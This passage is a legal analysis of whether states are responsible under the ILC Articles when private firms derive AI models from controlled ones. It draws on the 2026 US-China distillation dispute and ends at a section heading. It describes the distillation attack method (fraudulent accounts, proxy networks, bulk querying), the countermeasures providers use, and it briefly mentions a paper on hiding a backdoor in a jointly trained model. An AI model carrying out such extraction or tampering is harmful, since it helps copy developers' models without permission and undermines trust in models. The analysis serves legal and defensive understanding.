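# State responsibility for AI models that private firms derive from controlled models

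## Derivatives, private firms and the basic rules of state responsibility

State responsibility is the branch of international law that determines when a state must answer to other states for breaking an international obligation. Its classic cases concern mined straits, occupied embassies and foreigners who lost their property abroad, but the same rules apply to AI models. Private companies build the most capable models, and other private companies can derive their own models from them, sometimes against the wishes of the original developer and its government. When this happens across a border, the company that made the derived model is the obvious party for the aggrieved government to pursue. Whether that government also has a claim against the company's state is less clear. It depends on the general rules on when private conduct counts against a state, and on any treaties the two states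 have made.

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. A *controlled model* is one for which a national law or an international agreement restricts the transfer of weights or capabilities. A *derivative* is a model made from another model.

### Two ways to make a derivative

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model. The firm runs new examples through the model in batches and, after each batch, adjusts the weights slightly so that the outputs move closer to the examples. If the original weights are W, the result is W + ΔW, where the change ΔW is usually small compared with W. In LoRA, a popular low-cost method, the firm leaves W unchanged and trains only a small set of extra numbers to add to it. Either way, the derivative keeps most of what the original developer paid to produce. The firm needs a copy of W unless it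 uses a provider's fine-tuning service, in which case the weights stay with the provider. Merging, which combines the weights of two or more models into one, also requires copies.

A developer can distill a model without having a copy of it. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) defines distillation as a process in which a "student" model replicates the capabilities of a stronger "teacher" by training on the teacher's outputs. An ordinary customer can obtain those outputs through an API, the interface through which outside programs send a model prompts and receive its answers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes the procedure: the student's developer sends queries to the teacher, then trains the student on each query paired with the teacher's answer. In the *DistillGuard* (2026) experiments, the researchers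 used LoRA to fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers to 10,000 queries, then tested it on three benchmarks that they had kept out of the training.

The same experiments show that the provider has control over this channel. It can paraphrase its answers before sending them, insert an occasional wrong one, or remove the reasoning to make the answers less useful for training another model. It has no comparable control over a copy of its weights on someone else's machine.

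Fine-tuning a copied model and distilling one differ in whose weights the firm starts from. The word "fine-tuning" is not enough to tell them apart, because distillation can involve it too, and *DistillGuard* fine-tuned its student. A firm that fine-tunes a copied model must possess the original model's weights, whereas a firm that distills starts from weights of its own and needs only access to the other model's outputs. A rule against stealing, exporting or holding weights therefore covers the first firm but not the second, because in distillation the teacher's weights never leave the provider's computers. The provider sends the second firm everything it receives in reply to its queries, even if the firm lied about who was asking. Calling distillation unlawful therefore requires a rule about access, or about what a customer may do with the answers.

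### Firm F and States A and B

One invented case makes the legal rules easier to test. A developer in State A has built a model, and State A's national law controls it. Firm F, a private company in State B, makes a derivative without permission. State A is the *origin state* and State B the *developer's state*. F can go about it in three ways:

- **Variant 1.** F fine-tunes stolen weights. It took part in the theft, or at least knew of it.
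- **Variant 2.** F distills the model. It opens accounts with State A's developer under false names, sends queries in bulk, and trains a student on the answers.
- **Variant 3.** F fine-tunes weights that someone else has leaked. It downloads them from a public site and had no part in the leak.

Variant 2 is closest to the accusations made from 2024 to 2026 in the dispute between the United States and China over distillation. Variant 3 is useful because it separates possession from theft, since F has the weights but somebody else stole them.

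At first, State B has done nothing. It owns no part of F, gave F no orders, has no agreement with State A about AI models, and learns of the derivative from the newspapers. Facts about State B's role come later, one at a time.

Whether one model descends from another is a separate question of evidence, which developers try to answer with tools such as watermarks hidden in a teacher model's outputs. The example assumes that descent has been proved.

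### The ILC Articles and their standing

The general rules are in the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), usually called the ILC Articles. The Commission is a United Nations body of 34 independent experts who codify international law and propose developments in it. The Articles are not a treaty.

The articles on state responsibility took decades to write. The French jurist Alain Pellet, in *The ILC's Articles on State Responsibility for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, traces the effort back to a 1930 League of Nations conference, which failed because of disagreements among states, especially between the European and Latin American ones. The International Law Commission began its own study in 1955. Its first rapporteur, the Cuban jurist F. V. García-Amador, concentrated on injuries to foreigners and their property, and so ran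 into the same dispute that had defeated the League's attempt. Roberto Ago of Italy, who took over in 1963, set aside the duties that states owe each other and proposed to codify only the general rules on what happens when a state breaks a duty, whatever the duty is. Pellet credits this change with ending the deadlock. Even so, the Commission completed its first full draft only in 1996 and the final 59 articles in 2001, under its fifth rapporteur, the Australian James Crawford.

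In December 2001 the UN General Assembly "took note" of the Articles, annexed them to resolution 56/83, and commended them to governments without deciding whether they should become a treaty. None of the later resolutions listed by the International Law Commission settles that question. In the latest, resolution 80/159 of December 2025, the Assembly again acknowledged the Articles' "importance and usefulness" and put the question of a convention back on the agenda for its eighty-third session, in 2028.

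A text that nobody has ratified can still state binding law, because much of international law is custom, meaning rules that states follow in practice and accept as legally required. Where an article restates custom, the rule binds the United States and China like every other state. Tribunals have generally treated the Articles as restating custom. The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012) counts 154 instances, up to January 2010, in which courts, tribunals and other bodies referred to the Articles, their drafts or the Commission's commentaries. One investment tribunal, in *Corn Products v. Mexico* (2008), noted that the Articles were generally accepted as the "most authoritative statement" of the rules. Another, in *Archer Daniels Midland v. Mexico* (2007), described them as largely a restatement of custom, but partly "progressive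 development", the Commission's term for proposals that go further than existing law.

Governments tend to be cautious about how far the Articles reflect customary international law. In October 2025 the United States Mission to the United Nations' *Statement at the 80th General Assembly Sixth Committee* (2025) repeated the American view that "certain articles go beyond existing customary international law", and opposed a convention. The United Kingdom's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2025), delivered the same day, concedes that states still disagree on the question, but finds the Articles "increasingly embedded" in practice. According to the United Nations' summary of that debate, *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*, other delegations wanted a convention and argued that it would bring more legal certainty and put states on an equal footing.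 Pellet quotes a British worry from an earlier round that a convention with few parties could have a "de-codifying effect" and leave the rules weaker.

This probably matters little for Firm F at the first step. The American statement does not name the articles that it thinks go too far, but it describes many of the Articles as an authoritative guide that states use "in attributing and responding to internationally wrongful acts". In Pellet's history, the fiercest fights were over countermeasures, the settlement of disputes and the idea of state "crimes". A claim that rests on the basic definition of a wrongful act is less open to challenge than one that depends on those later parts.

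### Attribution and breach

Under Article 1, every internationally wrongful act of a state entails its international responsibility. Article 2 supplies the definition. A state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct, whether an action or an omission,

- (a) is attributable to the state under international law, and
- (b) breaches an international obligation of that state.

A state is responsible for an act only if the act is legally its own and breaches its international obligations. The International Court of Justice applied both conditions in its 1980 judgment on the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran. It asked first how far the acts in question were legally Iran's, and then whether they were compatible with Iran's obligations.

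*Attribution* is the legal step that treats the conduct of a person or company as the state's own. It is necessary because a state can act only through people, and the law has to determine which people act for it. Attribution does not determine whether the conduct was lawful or how strict the state's duty was. In 2002, an arbitral committee in the *Vivendi* case against Argentina treated a tribunal's phrase "a strict liability of attribution" as confusing the question of whose conduct it was with the separate question of whether the state was responsible strictly or only for lack of care.

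A state commits a *breach* only if the obligation bound it at the time of the act (Article 13). If State B joins an AI treaty the year after F finished training, the treaty does not apply to the training. The obligation must also be international. State A's export-control statute is domestic law, so F can violate it in all three variants without any breach by State B. Conversely, if State B does owe State A an international obligation, it cannot defend itself by showing that its own law allows what F did (Article 3).

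Article 2 does not mention damage. García-Amador had treated injury as the source of responsibility; Ago dropped it, a change Pellet calls a "conceptual revolution", and France and Argentina later tried unsuccessfully to restore it. Under the Commission's commentary, reprinted in the United Nations volume, whether damage is required depends on the obligation in question. A state that has promised to pass a certain law breaches that obligation by not passing it, and no one has to show a loss. Other obligations are breached only if harm occurs. Whether intention is required also depends on the obligation. So State A might not need to prove what loss the derivative caused its developer, or that State B intended any harm, but it cannot know this until it has identified the obligation it relies on.

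Lawyers separate primary from secondary rules. *Primary rules* set out what states must and must not do, such as respecting an embassy, performing a treaty, or keeping their territory from becoming a source of certain harms. *Secondary rules* determine when a breach of a primary rule makes a state responsible, and what follows from it. A responsible state must stop the wrongful act if it is continuing and make full reparation. If it does neither, the injured state may, under certain conditions, take countermeasures, which means not performing one of its own obligations in order to press the other state to comply.

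The ILC Articles contain only secondary rules. A state cannot breach them by letting a firm distill a model, just as a person cannot breach the rules on calculating damages. Pellet, a little wryly, calls the distinction between primary and secondary rules a "myth" that became a "credo" at the Commission, and thinks Ago's original idea was simpler than the theory that grew around it. The distinction is still useful, because a government that complains of "irresponsible" conduct over AI models has not yet made a legal claim. It has to identify an obligation that State B owed to it under a primary rule, and for AI models this may be the harder half of the case.

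### Private conduct is not the state's conduct

The other half begins with a presumption in State B's favour. A state answers for its organs of government and for others who act as its agents, but the conduct of private persons is not, as such, attributable to it. In its commentary on attribution, the International Law Commission observes that a state could in theory be held responsible for everything its nationals, residents and registered companies do. The Commission explains that international law does not go that far, both to confine responsibility to conduct that engages the state as an organisation and to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account, without a public authority behind them.

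State B is therefore not responsible for Firm F's conduct merely because F is registered there, employs its citizens as engineers or uses servers on its territory. On the bare facts of the example, State B is not responsible in any of the three variants. F may still face prosecution or a lawsuit in State A, but those proceedings would be against F rather than State B.

Despite the presumption, a state can be responsible for its own failure to act in response to private conduct. The Commission illustrates this with the *Tellini* affair of 1923, in which unknown attackers on Greek territory murdered the chairman and several members of an international commission marking out the border between Greece and Albania. A panel of jurists advised the League of Nations that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent it and to pursue and punish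 the criminals. Greece could therefore have been responsible for failing to take those measures, but not for the killings themselves. Later cases also based responsibility on a state's failure to act. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), it was enough that Albania knew, or must have known, of mines in its waters and warned no one. In the Tehran case, the Court held Iran responsible for its authorities' "inaction" when the situation plainly called for them to protect the embassy.

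State B could be responsible in several ways when F, a private firm, makes a derivative. F may be part of the state, or may exercise governmental powers given to it by State B's law (Articles 4 and 5). State B may have instructed, directed or controlled F in making the derivative, or may later acknowledge and adopt F's conduct as its own (Articles 8 and 11). State B may also have owed State A a duty to prevent the harm and done too little to prevent it, in which case it is responsible for its own omission but not for F's conduct. Finally, a treaty between the two states may make each responsible for its developers on special terms, which under Article 55 take precedence over the general rules.

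## What is alleged about governments in the distillation dispute

To use any of these rules, a government in State A's position needs to know what the other state's officials ordered, supported, knew about or left alone. In the dispute between the United States and China over distillation, American companies and agencies have mostly published details about firms, including who queried which model and how. They have published much less about what the Chinese government knew, wanted or did.

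### The companies' accusations

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accused the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the firms used proxy services that resell it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation queries with unrelated customers' requests.

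Anthropic identified the firms from IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Outsiders cannot check these findings because Anthropic did not publish the underlying logs, but the findings are specific and all point to the firms and their staff.

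Anthropic made only general remarks about the Chinese state. It wrote that distillation helps foreign labs, "including those subject to the control of the Chinese Communist Party", to undercut the purpose of American export controls, and it warned that such labs can pass what they extract to military and surveillance systems. It did not say which labs the Party controls, or report that an official had asked for any of the three campaigns. Anthropic also found that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, which it thought was probably done to train DeepSeek's own models to steer away from those subjects. This touches on the state's interests, but a company subject to Chinese censorship has its own reasons to do it.

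OpenAI had made a similar complaint eleven days earlier, in a memo to the House of Representatives' select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. That complaint was also against a firm's staff. Seetharaman and Arámburo, reporting for Reuters, quote a passage from the memo about accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" that were finding ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

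American politicians and policy advocates went further. The committee's Republican chair, John Moolenaar, called the practice "part of the CCP's playbook: steal, copy, and kill", in a statement that Taipei Times (2026) quotes. Moolenaar accused the Party itself, but did not mention any order, plan or payment in the quoted remarks. In written testimony to the same committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood argued that Chinese methods of taking American AI, "in their natural limit", involve substantial support from the Party's national security apparatus. Mahmood was predicting where such methods lead, including some that the Party might use in the future, and did not report that the state was already providing this support.

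Helen Toner heads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026), she called the evidence that Chinese AI companies distill American models "strong", but thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. By her account, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all treated the conduct as a breach of their terms of service, which is a complaint against a customer.

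### The White House memorandum and the September advisory

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent the heads of government departments a memorandum on distillation, NSTM-4. In its main finding, quoted by the think tank CNAS (2026), Kratsios accuses "foreign entities, principally based in China" of deliberately distilling American frontier models on an industrial scale. The quoted wording identifies where the entities are based but not whom they work for. The headlines of Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) and ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* name China itself as the accused.

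Kratsios promised to share information with American developers, help them coordinate their defences, and explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. A day later the State Department sent a cable telling its diplomats abroad to raise the matter with other governments. According to Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), which draws on Reuters' report of the cable, the State Department also complained of efforts by "Chinese companies".

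The first official American allegation about what the Chinese government knew came on 8 September 2026, in joint advisory AA26-251A from the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI. The advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, names six firms: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies accuse them of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and list many of the models that each firm used.

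Two passages mention the Chinese government. The executive summary says the six firms extracted the tokens "likely with Chinese government awareness". The section on attribution says the Chinese AI sector turned to a comprehensive distillation strategy "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". These claims differ, because an official could know that the whole industry relies on distillation, which Chinese researchers write about openly, without knowing that Moonshot was querying Claude through proxies. Neither passage names a ministry, gives a date or explains how the agencies know.

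The agencies do not back up either phrase where they use it. After the sentence about the government's knowledge, they turn to the proxy services and then to the findings on each company. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a detailed account of the advisory, reports no direct evidence of state direction or coordination and describes the government's awareness as an inference. The agencies wrote the advisory for unrestricted circulation, so they may have left out intelligence that outsiders cannot assess.

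The agencies also do not allege that the state directed the firms. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) summarizes the wording as "awareness, not direction". CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* makes a slightly stronger claim, that the practice is "tacitly encouraged but not directed" by leaders in Beijing. The encouragement is probably the reporter's interpretation, since the agencies' summary and their paragraph on the government mention only awareness and knowledge.

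Even in the advisory's account of the firms, at least some of the dates or model names must be wrong. The agencies allege that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, well after DeepSeek released R1. This is a reason not to treat the advisory's lists as exact, but it does not clear DeepSeek, which Anthropic and OpenAI had each accused on the basis of their own records.

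### Official encouragement and the talks in Chengdu

Chinese documents provide better evidence of the state's attitude. In November 2026 Reuters published a review of more than 300 of them, including academic papers, patents, company disclosures, recruitment notices and government papers (carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). Reuters found that Beijing encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper and easier to use across Chinese manufacturing, but found nothing in the government documents instructing companies to distill American models.

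A government can want small, cheap models in its factories without caring which large models they are distilled from, and Chinese models would serve that policy as well as American ones. In Reuters' examples of distillation from American models, universities and companies did the work. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model, and using the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.

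Because the researchers published this work, it is easy to believe that officials knew Chinese developers were training on American outputs. The published work is weaker evidence that officials knew about fraudulent accounts, which researchers would have no reason to mention in a technical paper. Whether general encouragement could ever amount to control of a firm is a separate legal question.

Three people familiar with the discussions told Reuters that US Commerce Department officials also raised the matter directly with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu in July 2026. The officials expressed concern about developers who collect the output of American models, and warned that some of this could amount to intellectual-property theft. Reuters' account of the Chinese response comes from a US official, who said the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open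 to acting where the conduct was intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitment. Neither the Commerce Department nor the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, answered Reuters' request for comment.

If the account is right, the American government had complained directly to Chinese regulators by July 2026, two months before the agencies wrote that Beijing was "likely" aware. Most of the conduct in the advisory happened before then, and there is much less public evidence that Beijing was aware of it during that earlier period. Whether the talks gave China legal notice depends on what duty it had to prevent the conduct.

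### China's answer

The Chinese commerce ministry replied the day after the advisory. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published by the state-run *Global Times*, report that a ministry spokesperson called the allegations groundless and without legal basis. The spokesperson said that distillation is a common way for models to learn from one another and a neutral technique used by developers worldwide, including American companies, and that calling it an attack showed American anxiety and a double standard. The spokesperson also accused Washington of technological hegemony, seeking a monopoly over computing power and trying to suppress competition, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies on this pretext.

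The ministry had already claimed in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. China's embassy in Washington had also dismissed the April memorandum as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. Moonshot denied in July that it had built its Kimi K3 model by distillation. None of the six firms responded to journalists' questions about the advisory, The Next Web reports.

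The two governments disagree less than they appear to about whether distillation is a neutral technique. The American agencies describe it as "legitimate and useful". They object to how the firms got access, through proxies and in breach of the providers' terms, and the ministry's reply, as *Global Times* reports it, does not address that. The spokesperson's point about legal basis is harder to dismiss. The agencies complain of broken terms of use and a threat to American technological leadership, but it is not obvious which rule, if any, a state breaks when a firm does these things. The spokesperson is not reported as saying anything specific about what the government knew.

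Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing, in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, calls the legal status of distillation ambiguous and argues that Washington has turned a question about technique and intellectual property into one of national security. Xiao also sees state involvement on the American side, arguing that American AI companies, through advisory bodies and export controls, now "function, in part, as instruments of strategic policy". Liu Wei of Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, whom Chen and Li quote, accuses Washington of forcing a link between the actions of companies and those of the Chinese government and military to justify more sanctions.

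The most detailed analysis, from Fudan University in Shanghai, cites precedents from American universities, such as Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, both trained on data from GPT models. It also notes that no court has clearly decided whether distilling a competitor's model infringes intellectual property, and that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. It attributes much of Chinese firms' progress to their own work on model architecture, which a student model cannot acquire just from a teacher's answers.

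Its example of an American company distilling a Chinese model is less convincing. Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model by fine-tuning the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot had released openly, so this was not distillation. Alpaca and Vicuna are closer comparisons, though Toner's distinction applies to them too: people in the field largely accept distillation by academics who are not building a commercial rival.

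*Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) summarises a Chinese scholar's proposal for a law that would let developers in China distill foreign models for a fixed fee, even if the foreign firm objected. The scholar, at Xiangtan University, argues that firms' clauses against distillation are practically unenforceable because copyright protects how something is expressed, not what it does. This is one academic's suggestion and is not evidence of government policy.

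### Military researchers

The strongest evidence of direct involvement by Chinese public bodies concerns the armed forces and is separate from the six firms' campaigns. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, had analysed over 60 of the papers. Reuters verified the literature and found about two dozen more cases.

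The clearest case comes from researchers in Unit 96941 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Because they considered outside models unsuitable for classified information, they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could do the same job entirely inside military networks. Reuters describes the unit as one for military intelligence and cyber warfare. Cheung, apparently discussing the same research, thinks the researchers may belong to the Rocket Force, which runs China's land-based missiles.

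Cheung describes another project, in which Xidian University worked with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police. The researchers had OpenAI's InstructGPT produce eight answers to each question, corrected the weaker ones by hand, and trained their own model on the results. At the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, researchers used Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a model that sorts social media posts for monitoring and moderation. Cheung explains that Chinese journals take a year or two to publish, so the papers mostly describe work with American models from 2023 and 2024.

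Much of the military work on distillation has no stated connection with American models. The PLA's National University of Defence Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model so that drones could analyse video when their communications were cut. The Academy of Military Sciences used it to run target recognition on tactical hardware in simulated naval operations. Reuters does not name an American teacher model in either case. Cheung concedes that most of the research on public security seems to involve distilling Chinese models, but adds that some of those models may derive partly from Western ones.

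Cheung's article also needs to be read with care. Three of its footnotes seem to be mixed up with one another, and one of its examples of hiding distillation from a model's provider cites a paper about planting a backdoor in a model that many parties train together. In that paper, distillation helps conceal the tampering and isn't used to copy a foreign model. Reuters' own check of the literature makes the general finding more reliable than some of the examples.

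These papers are evidence of what their own authors did. A military unit that trains a model on GPT-3.5's summaries has itself distilled an American model, but that does not mean anyone in the armed forces asked Moonshot or MiniMax to distill one. Liu's complaint about forced links has some weight here.

### The allegations by grade

The table grades what each source alleges about the Chinese state. *Awareness* means that officials knew of the distillation, *encouragement* means that they promoted distillation in general, and *support* means that they gave practical help. *Instruction* means that officials told firms to distill American models, and *use by the state* means that public bodies themselves distilled those models. No source in the table documents an instruction.

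| Source | Allegation about the Chinese state | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General remark that the Party controls some labs | None for the three campaigns |
| NSTM-4, in CNAS | None; the entities are "principally based in China" | None |
| NSA, CISA and FBI | The government "likely" knew | Awareness |
| Reuters' November review, in AsiaOne | Official papers promote distillation, without telling firms to distill American models | Encouragement |
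| Mahmood | The security apparatus would back such methods at their limit | Support, as a forecast |
| Moolenaar, in Taipei Times | Distillation is part of the Party's "playbook" | Hints at instruction, cites none |
| Reuters' August review, in AsiaOne | Military researchers trained models on American outputs | Use by the state |
| Cheung | Military and police-linked researchers did so | Use by the state |

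## Which international obligation a derivative could breach

Proof that officials in Beijing had ordered a company to distill Claude would not by itself make China responsible to the United States. The order would make the distillation China's own conduct, but the American government would still have to identify an international obligation that the distillation breached. State A would have the same problem if State B had told Firm F to make the derivative and, in Variant 1, to break in and steal the weights first. Everything F did would then count as State B's conduct, but State B may still not have breached any international obligation.

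### State A's law and the developer's terms

State A's most obvious complaint, that F broke State A's law, is not enough to establish a breach of international law. Brian Egan, then legal adviser to the US State Department, said in a 2016 speech that a cyber operation may violate another state's domestic law, but that this "is a separate question from whether such activities violate international law". The speech appears in *National position of the United States of America (2016)*, part of a collection of government statements kept by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia.

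Export controls illustrate the difference between breaking a country's law and breaching an international obligation. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) recounts the history of one such control, which the United States adopted on model weights in January 2025. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added advanced weights to the American control list as entry 4E091, with a presumption that the government would refuse licences for most destinations. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to start complying with it. If the control had taken effect, a person who sent covered weights abroad without a licence would have broken American law, but China would have owed the United States nothing under the rule because it had never agreed to it. The rule also would not have covered distillation.

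The developer's terms of service are further removed from international law, because they are a contract between a company and its customer. Even if the customer were a ministry of State B, breaking the contract would not be enough, because the International Law Commission's commentary does not treat a state's breach of contract as a breach of international law in itself.

It is unclear how much domestic law a distiller breaks. *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (Lee, 2026) argues that the legal stakes depend on how the distiller got access to the teacher model and on the contractual or statutory limits to that access. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) reviews the American statutes and finds little that covers the training itself. Copyright does not protect a model's answers unless a human contributed enough to count as their author, and training on the answers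 copies none of the developer's code. Patents offer little protection either, since a distiller does not need to use any patented method.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking statute, is more promising. In *Van Buren* (2021) the Supreme Court read it as covering entry into parts of a system that are closed to the user. Violating the terms of service while using a part that is open to the user is generally not enough. But providers often cut off accounts that seem to be distilling, and a distiller who returns under a false name is in a weaker legal position. Sokhansanj compares this to *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of defendants who used other people's credentials to get past the login of a public website. F's false accounts in Variant 2 look more like the conduct in *Cuomo* than like an ordinary breach of terms.

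American proposals for retaliation mostly rely on domestic powers as well. A June 2026 analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, recommends using the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign firms, and imposing sanctions under emergency economic powers. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk 2026) proposes sanctioning laboratories for industrial-scale fraud but not for distillation itself. The United States can take such measures without showing that China broke international law, which may be why so few of the people proposing them try to show it.

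### Sovereignty over computer networks

The broadest rule that State A could invoke is respect for its territorial sovereignty. If State B's agents had crossed the border and copied the weights onto a disk, few lawyers would dispute that this was a violation. Governments disagree about whether it is also a violation for agents to copy the weights over the internet from their own country. By 2025, 33 states, the African Union and the European Union had published their positions on international law in cyberspace, according to ComplexDiscovery's *University of Exeter and CCDCOE Publish Cyber Law Handbook Guiding Nation States*. The governments that have taken a view on sovereignty fall roughly into three camps.

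Some states hold that any unauthorised access by a state to foreign systems breaches sovereignty. In CCDCOE's *National position of France (2019)*, France says that any cyberattack on French digital systems does so if it is carried out by a state organ or by people whom a state instructs or controls. Opinio Juris' *France's Declaration on International Law in Cyberspace* (2019) explains that penetrating a system is enough, because France counts a breach of confidentiality as an attack. The African Union took the same position in January 2024 on behalf of its 55 member states. CCDCOE's *Common position of the African Union (2024)* calls "any unauthorized access by a State" to infrastructure on foreign territory unlawful, and rejects any minimum level of harm. Until then, only France, Iran and Switzerland had endorsed this view, according to Opinio Juris' *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses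 Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024).

Most Western governments accept that sovereignty is a binding rule online but think a remote operation breaches it only if it does some harm. Germany, Japan and New Zealand take this view. The usual reference is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a restatement of the law by a group of international experts. Kurosaki, a professor of international law at Tohoku University in Japan, summarises its threshold as physical damage, loss of functionality, or interference with inherently governmental functions.

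States have not settled whether sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace. The British government denies that it is. Jeremy Wright, then Attorney General, said so in a 2018 speech quoted by Just Security, and the UK government's *Application of international law to states' conduct in cyberspace* (2021) repeats that the general concept of sovereignty supports no prohibition beyond the one on intervention. The United States has avoided committing itself. Egan said in 2016 that government lawyers were still studying when an operation violates sovereignty. In 2021, in a compendium of national positions published by the United Nations, the American government wrote that remote operations are not unlawful "per se", though some could be "in certain circumstances". Opinio Juris counts the United States among the states that require harm, but the American texts better fit Kurosaki's reading, which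 counts it among those that want to keep their freedom to operate.

Austria's position is hard to classify. Its statement, in CCDCOE's *National position of Austria (2024)*, starts from a test close to the *Tallinn Manual*'s but adds that industrial cyber espionage against corporations "may also violate" sovereignty. Kurosaki asks why breaking into an AI developer's training systems should not violate sovereignty if breaking into a chip manufacturer does. The parallel is fair, though by saying "may", Austria commits itself to very little. Austria's own example of unlawful espionage also involves considerable disruption, because the foreign ministry that discovers the intruder shuts down its whole system and runs a temporary one while it cleans up.

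#### Copying the weights

In Variant 1, State B violates the sovereignty rule, as France and the African Union understand it, once F enters the developer's network. Governments that require harm would probably find no violation, because copying the model leaves the original in place and running, no machine fails, and a private company's servers perform no governmental function. Under the British view, State A has no sovereignty claim.

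Kurosaki mentions a possible middle position, argued by the legal scholar Chircop, under which the harm need only be more than trivial. A state that has put weights under export control for national security reasons has at least shown that it does not consider their loss trivial. Other governments may resist this argument because it would let State A make an intrusion more serious by passing a law. The argument is also harder for the United States to make, because it repealed its control.

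Past practice is discouraging for State A. In *The Application of International Law to State Cyberattacks*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, Moynihan (2019) concludes that a state's hack of a single private company will generally violate neither sovereignty nor the rule on intervention. Two attacks on companies in the United States in 2014 did more visible damage than quiet copying does. In the first, attackers thought to be Iranian wiped hard drives at the Sands Casino and permanently destroyed a vast quantity of data. The FBI investigated, but the American government did not describe the attack as a breach of international law. Later that year, an attack on Sony Pictures put more than 70 per cent of the company's computers out of action, apparently to stop the release of a film about North Korea. The American government blamed North Korea and imposed sanctions, but Secretary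 of State John Kerry spoke only of violated "international norms".

Even for the first camp, only the break-in violates State A's sovereignty. F does the fine-tuning later, on its own machines in State B, without entering anyone else's network. If F had instead bought the weights from thieves with no connection to State B, and State B had ordered only the fine-tuning, State A would have no sovereignty claim under any of the three views.

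#### Querying a public interface

Variant 2 is harder. F sends questions to an interface that the developer has opened to customers, and the developer's servers return answers. For the African Union, the answer depends on whether this access is "unauthorized", a word that its paragraph on the subject does not define. State A would argue that the developer never agreed to serve F and that F lied to get its accounts. State B would answer that F used the same interface as customers and saw only what a customer could see.

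Governments are very unlikely to let the developer's terms of service decide the point, because a company could then change the limits of international law by editing them. Under a narrower reading, like the one in *Van Buren*, the question would be whether F got past a real barrier. State A's best fact would then be that F opened new accounts after the developer had banned the old ones. The French test helps State A less, because answers that the developer itself sends out are not confidential in any ordinary sense. Governments that require harm would see none here, since F pays for its queries and the servers work normally.

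Sovereignty protects the state where the computers are. If a developer in State A answers queries from a data centre in another country, any claim would belong to that country rather than to State A.

Variant 3 raises no sovereignty issue under any camp's view, because F downloads a file from a public site and enters no closed system, regardless of what the leaker did earlier. If State B had ordered none of this, none of the three variants would raise a sovereignty issue, because both France and the African Union limit the rule to acts of states and of people acting for them.

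### Intervention and espionage

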